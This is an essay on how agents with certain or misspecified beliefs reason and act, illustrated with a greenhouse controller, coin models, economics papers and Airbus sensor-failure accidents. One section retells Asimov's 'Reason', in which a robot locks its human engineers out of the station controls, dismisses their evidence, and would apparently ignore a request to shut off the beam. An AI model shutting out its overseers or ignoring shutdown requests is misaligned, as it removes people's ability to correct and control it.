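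An auxiliary assumption is easier to blame fairly if somebody can test it separately. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen that indicated charged particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants, in a similar experiment, saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes just as often when no particles could have been present. This gave him a reason to distrust them besides their disagreement with Rutherford, whereas the greenhouse controller has only the conflicting reading.

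Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, apply the same analysis to conspiracy theories. Someone nearly sure that Princess Diana is alive can watch footage of her funeral and conclude that the media are helping with a cover-up. Poth and Dolega argue that this reasoning can obey every rule of probability. They think that if such believers are irrational, it is because the believers fail over time to settle on a stable, well-confirmed set of beliefs. They contrast this with Watergate, where some people explained the Nixon administration's denials as a cover-up and the Oval Office tapes later proved them right.

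Poth and Dolega expect a rational believer to give up the core belief eventually, given enough contrary evidence. This depends on the core belief starting below 1 and on there being no single explanation that can cover all the evidence at once. The greenhouse controller may not meet these conditions. A believer who thinks that the cover-up extends to every newspaper, court and hospital is like a controller whose thermometers all share a power supply. More reports from those institutions will hardly change the believer's mind, even if the believer began with some doubt.

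### When accepted evidence strengthens a belief

In *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2018), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that this defence of human reasoning fails in one kind of case. A Bayesian agent can discount evidence, but should not believe a claim more strongly after accepting evidence that it takes to count against the claim. Mandelbaum cites an experiment, published by C. D. Batson in 1975, in which participants read an invented article about newly discovered letters where the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who accepted the article as true believed more strongly afterwards, while the beliefs of those who dismissed it were as strong as before.

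A reviewer suggested to Mandelbaum that a believer might think people would forge such evidence only if God existed. Mandelbaum replied that this reasoning rejects the evidence, whereas the believers in question had accepted it. His reply seems right but incomplete. Bayes' rule forbids an increase in belief only if the person thinks such letters are more likely to exist if Jesus was not the Son of God than if he was. Accepting the article does not strictly commit anyone to that view. Most readers would surely hold it, however, and it is hard to construct plausible priors on which genuine letters of this kind support Christianity.

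Mandelbaum also criticises attempts to fit Bayesian models to such findings after the fact. Alan Jern and colleagues built a model to explain why supporters and opponents of the death penalty both became more extreme after reading the same two conflicting studies. According to Mandelbaum, the model requires people to assume that researchers find whatever they already believe, and that most people disagree with them about the death penalty. He says nobody has produced evidence for either assumption, and the second conflicts with the well-known tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views. Jern and colleagues acknowledged their models could not explain why, in some studies, only people with strong opinions moved apart.

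Gershman wrote that people with sparse and deterministic auxiliary beliefs *would* resist contrary evidence if they reasoned by Bayes' rule. Resistance alone therefore doesn't show that someone is reasoning badly. He left open whether people do reason this way, and pointed out that nobody had yet measured their priors and auxiliary beliefs well enough to test his account properly. The increase that Mandelbaum describes can't occur in the certain controller, since a probability of 1 can't rise.

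### What an agent loses when it stops trusting a source

A controller that decides its thermometer is broken can no longer use its accurate readings. The loss is more gradual with a witness who sometimes makes mistakes, such as the gardener. Suppose the controller starts 95% confident that the gardener is reliable. A reliable gardener is wrong one time in a hundred, and an unreliable one answers at random. The controller assigns a probability of 0.3 to the vent being open. Because it is certain that the air is warm, it counts every report of cold as an error.

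| Earlier reports of cold | Gardener is reliable | Vent is open, once the gardener says so |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| One | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Two | 0.008 | 0.30 |

After two reports of cold, the gardener's statement about the vent has almost no effect on the controller, even though the vent may well be open and may be the reason the greenhouse is cold.

A controller that holds its core belief at 0.999 also loses trust in the gardener at first. After two reports of cold, it gives the gardener only a 1.5% chance of being reliable. But if two independent thermometers then read 4, it gives up the core belief, and its trust in the gardener rises to about 99%, higher than before the reports. The certain controller's trust in the gardener stays below 1%, and it now distrusts both thermometers too. It comes to distrust each accurate source that reports the cold, so it also learns less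 from that source about everything else.

A designer can limit the damage by having the controller judge a source separately on each topic. A gardener it considers hopeless at judging temperature could still be reliable about vents. If the controller believes a thermometer reads exactly ten degrees too low, it can add ten to every reading and keep using it. Narrow judgments like these preserve more information than treating the whole source as unreliable, though a wrong correction will also make accurate readings wrong.

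Some people try to cause a general loss of trust. Gershman gives the example of the Trump administration calling mainstream news coverage "fake news". He thinks the tactic is powerful because it undermines faith in the entire "measurement device" rather than disputing any one report. He describes the tobacco industry's campaign against research on smoking in the same way. Someone who accepts such an accusation can explain away any future report from the source, even on matters where the source has no reason to mislead anyone.

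### Learning when the true hypothesis is missing

The certain controller is an extreme case of an agent with a misspecified model, meaning a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, such an agent's beliefs become confined to the hypotheses in its model that are closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, as evidence accumulates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much more complicated models.

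A coin shows how this works. It lands heads 70% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, a 50% chance of heads and a 60% chance. It starts out giving each of them probability 0.5. For a hypothesis on which heads has probability *q*, the divergence from the truth is

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ *q*) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ (1 − *q*))

This is the average amount per toss by which the hypothesis predicts worse than the truth does. With natural logarithms (ln), the unit is the nat. The divergence is about 0.082 nats for *q* = 0.5 and 0.022 for *q* = 0.6, so *q* = 0.6 predicts better than *q* = 0.5 by an average of about 0.061 nats per toss.

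Following the agent's odds gives the same figure. Each head multiplies its odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds are 1.2⁷⁰ × 0.8³⁰, or about 430 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads, the odds are a 27-digit number to 1. The agent has become practically certain of a false hypothesis, and further accurate observations make it more certain.

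The agent's degrees of belief always add up to 1, and it updates them correctly after every toss. It is fully coherent but still wrong, because coherence restricts how an agent spreads its belief over the hypotheses it considers and does not require it to consider the true one. "The chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6" acts as its core belief. The agent has no thermometer or gardener to blame for the extra heads, so it attributes them to luck.

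An outsider could see that something was wrong, because if the chance of heads were 0.6, the probability of 700 or more heads in 1,000 tosses would be less than one in a billion. The agent could run this check too, but it is not part of Bayes' rule. The rule only ranks the agent's hypotheses against one another, and 0.6 fits the tosses much better than 0.5.

Adding the true hypothesis would have fixed the problem even if the agent thought it very unlikely. With a prior of one in a million, "70% heads" would become as probable as "60% heads" after about 600 tosses, and nearly 5,000 times as probable after 1,000. With a prior of 0, its probability would stay at 0. Adding hypotheses for every probability of heads between 0.5 and 0.6 would not help, because 0.6 would still be the closest to the truth.

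The beliefs of an agent with a misspecified model may never converge, and Berk gave an example in which they don't. The same can happen with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. That lead drifts up and down without limit, so the agent forever switches between being nearly certain of one value and nearly certain of the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions under which an agent does converge on a single hypothesis, again without assuming that its model is right.

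In the greenhouse, flexible auxiliary beliefs can hide the problem completely. Suppose the air drops to 4 °C on 30% of winter nights, and the controller can learn how often its thermometers fail. It will conclude that a fault makes them show 4 °C on about 30% of winter nights. This predicts the displays perfectly, so comparing predicted and actual displays will not expose the error, although it could with the coin. The controller will still be wrong about the air on each of those nights. Only evidence unaffected by the supposed fault, such as frozen pipes, could reveal a mismatch, and the controller might find an explanation for that as well.

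The economists Bervoets, Faure and Renou, who use Berk's framework, identify a way an agent learning alone may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule when none of its candidate models exactly matches the truth.

### Leaving room for doubt

The most direct way to avoid these problems is to follow Cromwell's rule. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a version of it under which an agent's starting beliefs should not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any claim that could be either true or false. A small doubt can be enough to keep a belief revisable. If the controller held its core belief at one minus a trillionth, four independent thermometers reading 4 would lower it to about 0.02. But if there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared power fault, no number of thermometers on that supply would make a noticeable difference. A belief just short of certainty can therefore be unrevisable in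 practice if all the agent's evidence comes through one channel.

Lewis's restriction on starting beliefs does not stop an agent from becoming certain of what it later observes. *Bayesian Account of Diachronic Coherence and Dogmatic Attitudes* (2020), a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, points out that an agent applying Bayes' rule gives probability 1 to whatever it learns. An agent that follows the rule strictly therefore acquires a new unrevisable belief with every observation. For example, once the controller learns that "the display showed 4", it can never doubt this again, even if a video later shows that the figure was 14.

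The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that leaves the agent less than certain. If an observation changes the probability of *E* to a new value, the new probability of *H* is

*P*(*H* given *E*) × new *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* given not *E*) × new *P*(not *E*)

Suppose the nearly certain controller sees the display through condensation and is 70% sure that it shows 4. Its core belief would be at 0.67 if the display did show 4 and at 0.999 if it did not, so the belief falls to 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.999, or about 0.77. If the glass clears and the display shows 14, the controller can raise its belief again. The rule thus lets the controller revise its observations, but the certain controller's core belief still stays at 1, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.

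The 2020 paper concludes that certainty is acceptable and that these updating rules are at fault. It argues that an agent may give a claim probability 1 as long as the agent could later lower that probability, but Bayes' and Jeffrey's rules don't allow it to be lowered. Like Levi, the paper holds that an event with probability 0, such as an endless run of heads, need not be impossible. Some philosophers would instead give such a run an infinitesimal probability, greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. This would not help the controller, because if its doubt about the core belief were infinitesimal, a finite number of readings would multiply that doubt by an ordinary number and leave it infinitesimal.

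Bayes' rule gives no answer when *P*(*E*) is 0, because it requires dividing by *P*(*E*). This happens when a controller is certain of both its core belief and its thermometer, and the thermometer then reads 4. The paper does not offer a replacement rule, but Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi separately proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by division, so that *P*(*H* given *E*) can have a value even when *P*(*E*) is 0.

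One way to picture this is to give the controller a second set of degrees of belief, to use when something happens that had probability 0 in the first. A probability of 1 is then no longer permanent. Switching sets resembles moving to the next rank of possible worlds. Suppose the second set gives the core belief probability 0.5 and the thermometer a 0.99 probability of working. On reading 4, the controller switches to the second set and applies Bayes' rule, and the probability of its core belief falls from 1 to about 0.002.

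But the controller switches only if the reading had probability 0, and any doubt about the thermometer makes that probability positive. If it is certain of the core belief and gives the thermometer a 1% chance of being broken, a reading of 4 has probability 0.0002. The controller therefore stays with its first set of beliefs and keeps the core belief at probability 1. It can revise its belief about the cold only if it trusts the thermometer completely.

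A core belief has probability 1 in every set of degrees of belief that the agent could fall back on. Popper's system still assigns probabilities given the denial of such a belief, but it gives every statement probability 1, including both "the vent is open" and "the vent is shut", which is the probabilistic counterpart of explosion.

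## Whether an agent with a fixed false belief can act usefully

An agent that never corrects a false belief may still do its job well if the belief does not affect what it does. In "Reason", a 1941 short story collected in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. They assemble a robot, nicknamed Cutie, to take over from them. Cutie does not believe that they made it, because it assumes that no being can create another superior to itself. It concludes that its maker is the station's energy converter, which it calls the Master, and that Earth does not exist.

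After Donovan insults the Master, Cutie bars both men from the controls. They try to change its mind with evidence. Powell points out that some of the dots of light outside look like disks through a telescope, and Cutie answers that the magnification is there to help aim the beam. The telescope also shows extra stars, which Cutie calls an optical illusion. The men build a second robot while Cutie watches, and Cutie replies that they only put together parts the Master had made. Cutie has read every book in the library and thinks the Master supplied them for humans, whose minds are too coarse for the truth.

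The men are still shut out when an electron storm crosses the beam. A deviation of a hundredth of a millisecond of arc would burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. Cutie holds the beam a hundred times steadier than that. When the astonished engineers ask how, it says it merely kept the dials at equilibrium, as the Master willed. Powell decides to leave Cutie in charge and asks Donovan, "Then what's the difference what he believes!"

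### When a false belief does no harm

Powell's question has a fairly exact answer. A fixed false belief is harmless when it recommends the same acts as the truth in every situation the agent meets. Where the acts differ, the average loss is the sum, over all situations, of

how often the situation arises × (cost of the act the belief recommends − cost of the best act)

For Cutie, every term is zero as long as Earth needs steady dials. But if the receiving station caught fire and someone on Earth radioed a request to shut off the beam, an operator who believed in Earth would shut it off, while Cutie would presumably dismiss the message and keep the dials steady. Powell can infer little about such a case from the one storm he has seen Cutie handle.

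Robots in Asimov's stories have built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm humans. Powell thinks Cutie keeps the beam steady because of this law, whether or not the robot knows it. If he is right, the good results come from the robot's design, and its religion happens to fit. Because the story is fiction, it can only show that such a fit is conceivable. How often a false belief fits with useful action depends on the agent's job.

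### What a false belief costs in the greenhouse

The greenhouse controller's belief is much less suited to its job. Suppose frost would damage unheated plants on 5% of nights, when the air falls to 4 °C, and the air stays above 10 °C on all other nights. A frost night without heating costs 100. Heating costs 1 a night and always prevents the damage. As before, the thermometer works with probability 0.99, and a broken one shows one of fifty values at random, ten of which are below 10 °C.

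| Policy | Average cost per night |
|---|---|
| Never heat | 5.00 |
| Heat every night | 1.00 |
| Heat on any reading below 10 °C | 0.09 |
| Heat on exactly the frosty nights | 0.05 |

A controller that is certain frost is impossible never heats, and loses 5 a night on average. One that heats on any low reading loses about 0.09, nearly half of it from the rare frosts that a broken thermometer misses. A controller with the opposite fixed belief, that every night brings frost, would lose only 1 a night, even though it would be wrong on 95% of nights and the first controller is wrong on only 5%. If an agent must have a fixed false belief, the losses from acting on it matter more than how often it is wrong.

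The belief has no effect in summer, when no controller would turn on the heating. An owner who tested the controller in July would find nothing wrong, and even a trial of 20 winter nights has a 36% chance of including no frost.

A small doubt makes a large difference to these costs, because heating is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above 1%. A controller that holds its core belief at 0.999, and expects frost on 5% of nights if that belief is false, puts the chance of frost at about 20% after one reading of 4. It still thinks the air is probably warm, but it turns on the heating. It would leave the heating off after a single reading of 4 only if its initial doubt were smaller than about one in 25,000. Even with a doubt of about that size, a reading of 4 from a second, independent thermometer would lead it to turn on the heating.

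A controller that is certain there will be no frost also misjudges the value of information. Without a thermometer, the best policy is to heat every night at a cost of 1, so a thermometer that lowers the cost to 0.09 is worth about 0.9 a night. The controller would assign it no value for deciding when to heat.

Once the controller stops trusting its thermometer, it makes other decisions worse too. Suppose the greenhouse overheats on 2% of summer days, causing a loss of 40 unless the controller opens the roof vents, and opening them causes a loss of 1. If the controller trusts its thermometer, it can open the vents only on hot readings and lose about 0.03 a day on average. If it decided in January that the thermometer was broken, it can rely only on the overall 2% chance. Opening the vents would then prevent an average loss of 0.8 a day but cause a loss of 1, so the controller keeps them shut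 and loses 0.8 a day on average. It makes this mistake even though it has no false belief about summer temperatures.

The agent could replace the thermometer each time it suspects a fault. It would then trust the new one until the next frost, when it would again replace a working instrument. If a thermometer costs 20, this adds an average of 1 a night to the agent's losses.

The owner could avoid most of these problems without changing the belief by adding a fixed rule that the controller must heat on any reading below 10 °C, whatever it concludes about the thermometer. The controller would then act well on frosty nights for a reason unconnected with frost, much as Cutie tends its dials. But somebody else has to foresee each situation in which the belief would lead to a bad decision, and an owner who thought of frost may not have thought of the vents.

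### How acting on a false belief can make it worse

The controller's losses have been constant so far, but they can also grow. If it finds dead seedlings after a frost, it has to explain both the deaths and the reading. It might attribute the deaths to disease and spray the plants. If the spray harms them, the controller will find more dead seedlings and conclude that the disease is spreading.

Economists have worked out when this happens. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied an agent who is certain of having more ability than it really has. The agent learns about everything else by Bayes' rule and, each time, takes the action that looks best. Its results depend on its ability, its action and an unknown feature of its circumstances, which they call the fundamental. In one of their examples,

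output = ability + circumstances − loss from a mismatch between action and circumstances

In this example, a grower's harvest depends on skill and soil quality. Rich soil supports denser planting than poor soil, so the grower should match the density to the soil. The loss is half the mismatch, and everything is measured from the district's average, which is 0. The grower's true skill and the true soil quality are both 0, but the grower is certain that their skill is 1. Harvests vary with the weather, so each row of the table covers enough seasons to average out that variation.

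| Planting density | Harvest the grower expects | Average harvest | Soil quality the grower infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| −1.11 | −0.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| −1.41 | −0.41 | −0.70 | −1.60 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The grower starts with the right density and gets an average harvest of 0 instead of the expected 1. The grower cannot doubt their own skill, so they conclude that the soil is poor. A soil quality of −0.67 would explain the whole shortfall, with 0.67 coming from the soil itself and 0.33 from planting too densely for it. The grower therefore plants more sparsely. The soil is actually average, so this lowers the harvest, and the grower concludes that the soil is even worse than they thought.

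The process ends at −2, where the grower expects a harvest of −1 and gets it. A grower who could not change the density would have stopped at −0.67 with no loss of harvest, so being able to act on what was learned tripled the error about the soil and caused the loss.

Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the more the choice of action matters, the further the agent ends up from the best action. If the loss were 0.9 of the mismatch instead of half, the grower would end up believing the soil quality is −10 and getting a harvest of −9. Higher stakes worsen the error in this model instead of correcting it, because the grower's own mistakes lower the harvest further and the grower blames the soil for that loss too.

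Several observations are consistent with the model. A manager who expects too much of a team may respond to disappointing work by taking control and handing out duller tasks, which lowers morale and makes the work worse. A government that overrates its policies may take continuing drug problems as a reason to be harsher, and so make them worse. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, and other causes could produce the same patterns.

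An agent that underrates itself does much better. Suppose the grower is certain that its skill is −1. The first harvests are better than expected, so the grower infers that the soil is rich and plants too densely. The harvest then drops, which is evidence against rich soil. The grower ends up believing that the soil quality is 0.67 and getting a harvest of −0.33, so the loss is smaller than the original error of 1. Heidhues and colleagues show that an underconfident agent's loss in this example can never exceed its underconfidence, while an overconfident agent can lose any multiple of its overconfidence.

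Psychologists find that people are very reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves, which partly supports modelling them as completely certain of their ability, though that assumption may look extreme. In a variant of the model, an agent starts out unsure of its ability but always sees its own contribution too favourably, and it ends up with the same false belief about its circumstances. The fixed belief could also be any other belief that makes the agent expect too much, such as an inflated view of its country or organisation.

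The false belief can also be harmless, in a case that matches the condition drawn from "Reason". Suppose a team's output depends only on its members' combined ability and on one member's effort. That member overrates their own ability by 1 and eventually underrates their colleagues' by exactly 1. The two errors cancel, so the member estimates the team's combined ability correctly and chooses the right level of effort. The false belief does cause harm if the member can also replace a colleague, because that decision depends on the colleague's ability alone.

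### Errors that produce their own confirmation

The end point at −2 is an instance of Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that the economists Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. An action and a belief form such an equilibrium if

1. the action is the best one given the belief, and
2. of all the beliefs the agent's model allows, this one comes closest to predicting what that action produces.

"Closest" has the same meaning as in Berk's theorem, but Berk's observer has no effect on the data, like someone counting coin tosses. Here the agent's action affects what it observes, and the observations affect its next action.

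The grower's equilibrium is an estimated soil quality of −2, the only estimate at which the harvest matches what the grower expects. At −1, the grower expects a harvest of 0 and gets −0.5, so the estimate will fall. At −3, the grower expects −2 and gets −1.5, so the estimate will rise. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the agent's beliefs settle at such a point with probability 1. They also show that the agent's prediction errors then look just like the random noise it expected, so checking those errors would not reveal a problem with the model, even with unlimited data.

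A controller that never heats can be in the same position once it has learned to expect a false reading of 4 on 5% of nights. Leaving the heating off is then the best action given what it believes. Unless it also monitors the plants, it could lose 5 a night indefinitely without observing anything it didn't expect.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) examines an agent that begins with a fixed false belief about its ability but can switch to another model. Even with that option, overconfidence is more stable than underconfidence, because an overconfident agent's beliefs reinforce themselves. People often attribute the prevalence of overconfidence to the pleasure of thinking well of oneself, but this result suggests it may also be partly because underconfidence is easier to lose. An agent with an unrevisable belief is worse placed than either of these agents, since every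 model it could switch to must contain that belief.

Planning further ahead does not help much. Heidhues and colleagues mainly studied an agent that considers only the next result. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to agents who plan for the future, and proves that more overconfident agents still end up putting in less effort.

Experiments with people give the theory some support. Both *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) and *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* found that overconfident participants drew mistaken conclusions about their circumstances. In the second experiment, letting participants with biased beliefs try things out and gather new information did not correct those beliefs, and sometimes made them worse.

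*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same framework to AI systems, treating each one as a learner with a misspecified model. The system repeatedly chooses, from the world models it can represent, the one that best fits its data, and then takes the best action according to that model. On this account, an AI system could behave badly because it is responding rationally to a wrong model. If so, more training data of the same kind would not necessarily help. The framework assumes a single learner in an unchanging environment, which is a considerable simplification for systems that deal with many people and with one another.

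### Simulations of agents that reject unwelcome evidence

The grower and the controller accept their data but misinterpret them. Other agents reject some data, which can be useful when the data are bad. Justin and Trpin simulated such agents one at a time in *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering* and *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, using the example of clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass from their echo-chamber study. The agents knew which events influence which, but had to learn the probabilities.

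In each round of the simulation:

1. The agent received 100 observations, each recording which of the four events had happened.
2. It worked out the probabilities that best fitted these observations.
3. A normal agent adopted the new probabilities. A filtering agent first found the most probable combination of events under its old probabilities and under the new ones, and measured how well each combination hung together. If the new score was lower, it rejected the whole batch and kept its old probabilities.

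After 50 rounds, the researchers used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each agent's probabilities were from the truth. They tried three measures of coherence, including Shogenji's, and the choice made little difference.

They corrupted the evidence in two ways. In the noisy condition, each recorded value had a 5% to 30% chance of being reversed, so that "rain" became "no rain". In the misleading condition, each observation had a similar chance of coming from a false version of the world, such as one in which rain is much less likely to wet the grass. The agents' starting probabilities were off by up to 0.05 in the best case and up to 0.40 in the worst.

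Trpin and Justin also ran the simulation on Asia, a larger network of eight events. The table gives the normal agent's distance from the truth minus the filtering agent's, so a positive number means that filtering helped.

| Network and evidence | 5% spoiled, good start | 5% spoiled, poor start | 30% spoiled, good start | 30% spoiled, poor start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler, noisy | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
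| Sprinkler, misleading | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Asia, noisy | 0.09 | −0.45 | 1.43 | 0.53 |
| Asia, misleading | −0.04 | −0.46 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

Filtering helped most when the evidence was very noisy and the agent's starting beliefs were accurate. It mostly did harm when the evidence had little noise and the starting beliefs were inaccurate, because the agent rejected observations that would have corrected it. When the evidence was systematically misleading, filtering almost never helped, and it did more harm to agents that started with less accurate beliefs.

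In the shorter paper, Justin and Trpin suspected that the benefit of filtering under noise was partly due to stopping after 50 rounds, since filtering slowed the damage without preventing it. But the longer paper reports runs of 500 rounds in which the advantage was almost unchanged. Smaller batches of evidence made filtering somewhat less useful. With 20 observations a round instead of 100, its largest benefit on the sprinkler network fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

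It is less clear why filtering fails against misleading evidence. Justin and Trpin suggested that a biased source can offer a more coherent picture than the truth, so the agent accepts the false picture and then rejects accurate observations. This was the mechanism in their echo chambers, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the longer paper, they built the false world so that its most probable combination of events was *less* coherent than the true one, and filtering still did harm. In some runs, a filtering agent moved away from the truth while a normal agent in the same conditions moved towards it.

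The benefit under noise also needs qualification, because reversing 30% of the records at random biases them as well as scattering them. An event that really happens 10% of the time will appear in 34% of the records, because 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. The normal agent treats the records as accurate, so more of them only make it surer of the wrong figure. An agent that knew the error rate could recover the true figure, since (0.34 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 0.1. The simulations compare filtering with naive learning, and a better statistical method might well beat both.

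The simulations also did not include an agent that rejects all evidence. Filtering did best when the evidence was very noisy and the agent started with nearly correct probabilities. In those conditions, such an agent would have kept its starting probabilities and might have done even better. Much of the benefit of filtering may come from ignoring bad data, with coherence contributing little to the choice of what to ignore.

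*Coherence-Based Belief Revision in Evolutionary Computing* (Bartoš, 2026) describes a related simulation that rewarded coherence in another way. It compared seven methods for estimating the bias of a coin and let the faster and more accurate ones spread through a population. Methods that gave extra weight to coherent evidence, without rejecting any, won in three of ten conditions. A method that favoured the hypothesis closest to the observed frequency won in the other seven.

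An agent would need to know what kind of evidence it faces before deciding whether to filter it. Justin and Trpin concede that this is often hard, but think there are clues. Scientific consensus is some sign that the agent's starting beliefs are accurate, and industry funding is a warning of systematic bias. Justin and Trpin also propose a milder filter that rejects evidence only if it would greatly reduce coherence. These suggestions are sensible for an agent that can question its starting beliefs. But an agent with a core belief is certain that its starting belief about the disputed matter is accurate, so it will judge that it is in the favourable case whether or not it is.

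### What the models leave out

The filtering agents never act on their beliefs. The simulations score them on the accuracy of their probabilities, but the consequences in the greenhouse depend on which errors an agent makes. A controller could be very accurate about clouds, vents and sprinklers and still lose the plants through one false belief about frost. The filtering agents also accept or reject each batch as a whole and keep no record of which source sent what, so they cannot learn to distrust a biased source.

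The growers act, but the model makes it easy for a false belief to fit their results. Heidhues and colleagues assume that some state of the circumstances always fits the agent's average results. There might be no such state if the agent had to explain several independent kinds of result at once, such as the harvest, a soil test and a neighbour's crop on the same land. The agent's circumstances also never change. The examples involve colleagues, partners and citizens, but the model treats them only as part of the agent's surroundings, whereas real colleagues can argue back, resign or get the manager removed.

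None of the models includes an owner who notices the losses and replaces the agent, as Powell threatened to do before the storm. They also take as given how often the evidence is false and whether its errors are random or all in one direction. For machines that reject sensor readings, that information has to come from records of how real instruments fail.

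## Readings rejected as faulty in engineering and science

Engineers design many machines to reject some sensor readings, because sensors fail and acting on a false reading can be dangerous. A machine can check a reading only by comparing it with something else, such as other sensors, its own prediction, or the range of values its designers thought possible. Accident investigations and the histories of a few famous measurements record what happened when such comparisons went wrong.

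### Voting among sensors

Suppose a greenhouse has three thermometers, which read 15, 15 and 4. The controller could use the middle value, 15, which ignores a single stray reading however far off it is. Or it could take the mean, 11.3, and reject any reading too far from it. The readings of 15 are each 3.7 from the mean, and the 4 is 7.3 away. Whenever two of three sensors agree exactly, the third is twice as far from the mean as the other two, so this rule rejects it first.

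A voting controller has no fixed belief about the temperature. If the thermometers read 4, 4 and 15, it rejects the 15 and turns on the heating, whereas a controller with an unrevisable floor of 10 °C rejects both 4s. But voting works only if sensors rarely go wrong together in the same way. When two of the three thermometers are broken and show the same wrong figure, the vote rejects the only one that works. With the same independent failures as in the earlier examples, the chance of this is about 6 in a million. If there is also one chance in a thousand that a shared fault makes two of them stick at the same figure, that is about 170 times as likely.

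### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Flight 888T was a check of the aircraft's systems before it was returned to its owner, Air New Zealand. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by France's air accident investigators, describes how the crew lost control while testing the protections against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The A320 measures this "angle of attack" with three sensors on the fuselage.

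The aviation writer Albright reproduces the investigators' findings. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. The water froze at about 32,000 feet, and both sensors stuck at around 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising. Because they stuck at nearly the same time and at the same angle, the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

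To test the protections, the crew slowed the aircraft and waited for the computers to intervene. The computers did not detect a dangerous angle, because both frozen sensors still showed 4 degrees. The computers also used the frozen values to calculate the limit speeds on the pilots' displays, so the displayed limits fell as the aircraft slowed. The aircraft slowed past 107 knots, the lowest speed the protections should have allowed, and the stall warning sounded seven seconds later at 99 knots.

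The investigators inferred that sensor 3 was working because the warning sounded at close to the correct angle. In *Airbus crash/training flight*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, BOAC, PBL and NigelOnDraft (2010) disagreed about whether the frozen sensors had "outvoted" sensor 3. The findings support a narrower claim, that the two sensors that agreed made the protections inoperative while sensor 3 could still trigger an alarm. NigelOnDraft thought this design was sensible because a crew can ignore a false alarm, but one wrong reading should not be able to push the nose down.

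According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft's violent rolling and pitching then made its airspeed readings diverge, and the control system wrongly treated this second disagreement as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim. By then the trim had moved the tail surface to its full nose-up position, and nobody moved it back by hand. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first stall warning.

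The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had no training for such flights, and they improvised the test at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000. They also missed two independent checks. First, they did not read out the speeds at which the protections should act, which would have shown them before the stall that something was wrong. Second, the aircraft's computers had estimated its weight both from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight less the fuel used. The estimates disagreed, so the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed it.

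### A rejected sensor that was right

A similar fault occurred in November 2014 on an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, and this time the computers certainly rejected the good sensor. According to the manufacturer's account, reported by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), the flight computers compare each angle-of-attack value with the mean of all three and reject the air data unit that supplied any value too far from that mean. As long as units 1 and 2 both remain in use, later calculations use only those two. Sensor 3 can therefore affect the protections only if the computers reject one of the others, which is unlikely while sensors 1 and 2 agree.

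Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees eight minutes after take-off from Bilbao. The protections act at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster, and this threshold soon fell to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protections treated the frozen value as a dangerous angle and pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon losing 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct value. The captain stopped the descent by pulling his sidestick fully back, and then had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level.

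The crew recovered normal handling because the aircraft had automatically sent all three values, including the rejected one, to the airline's technicians. At first the technicians also suspected the wrong unit, because the fault message named sensor 3. They suggested switching unit 3 off if necessary, but that changed nothing. After studying the values, they suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and the crew switched off unit 2. The protections stopped acting 54 minutes after the computers had rejected unit 3, and the aircraft landed safely.

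The manufacturer then told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again. A later directive, published by the US Department of Transportation, requires new flight-control software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

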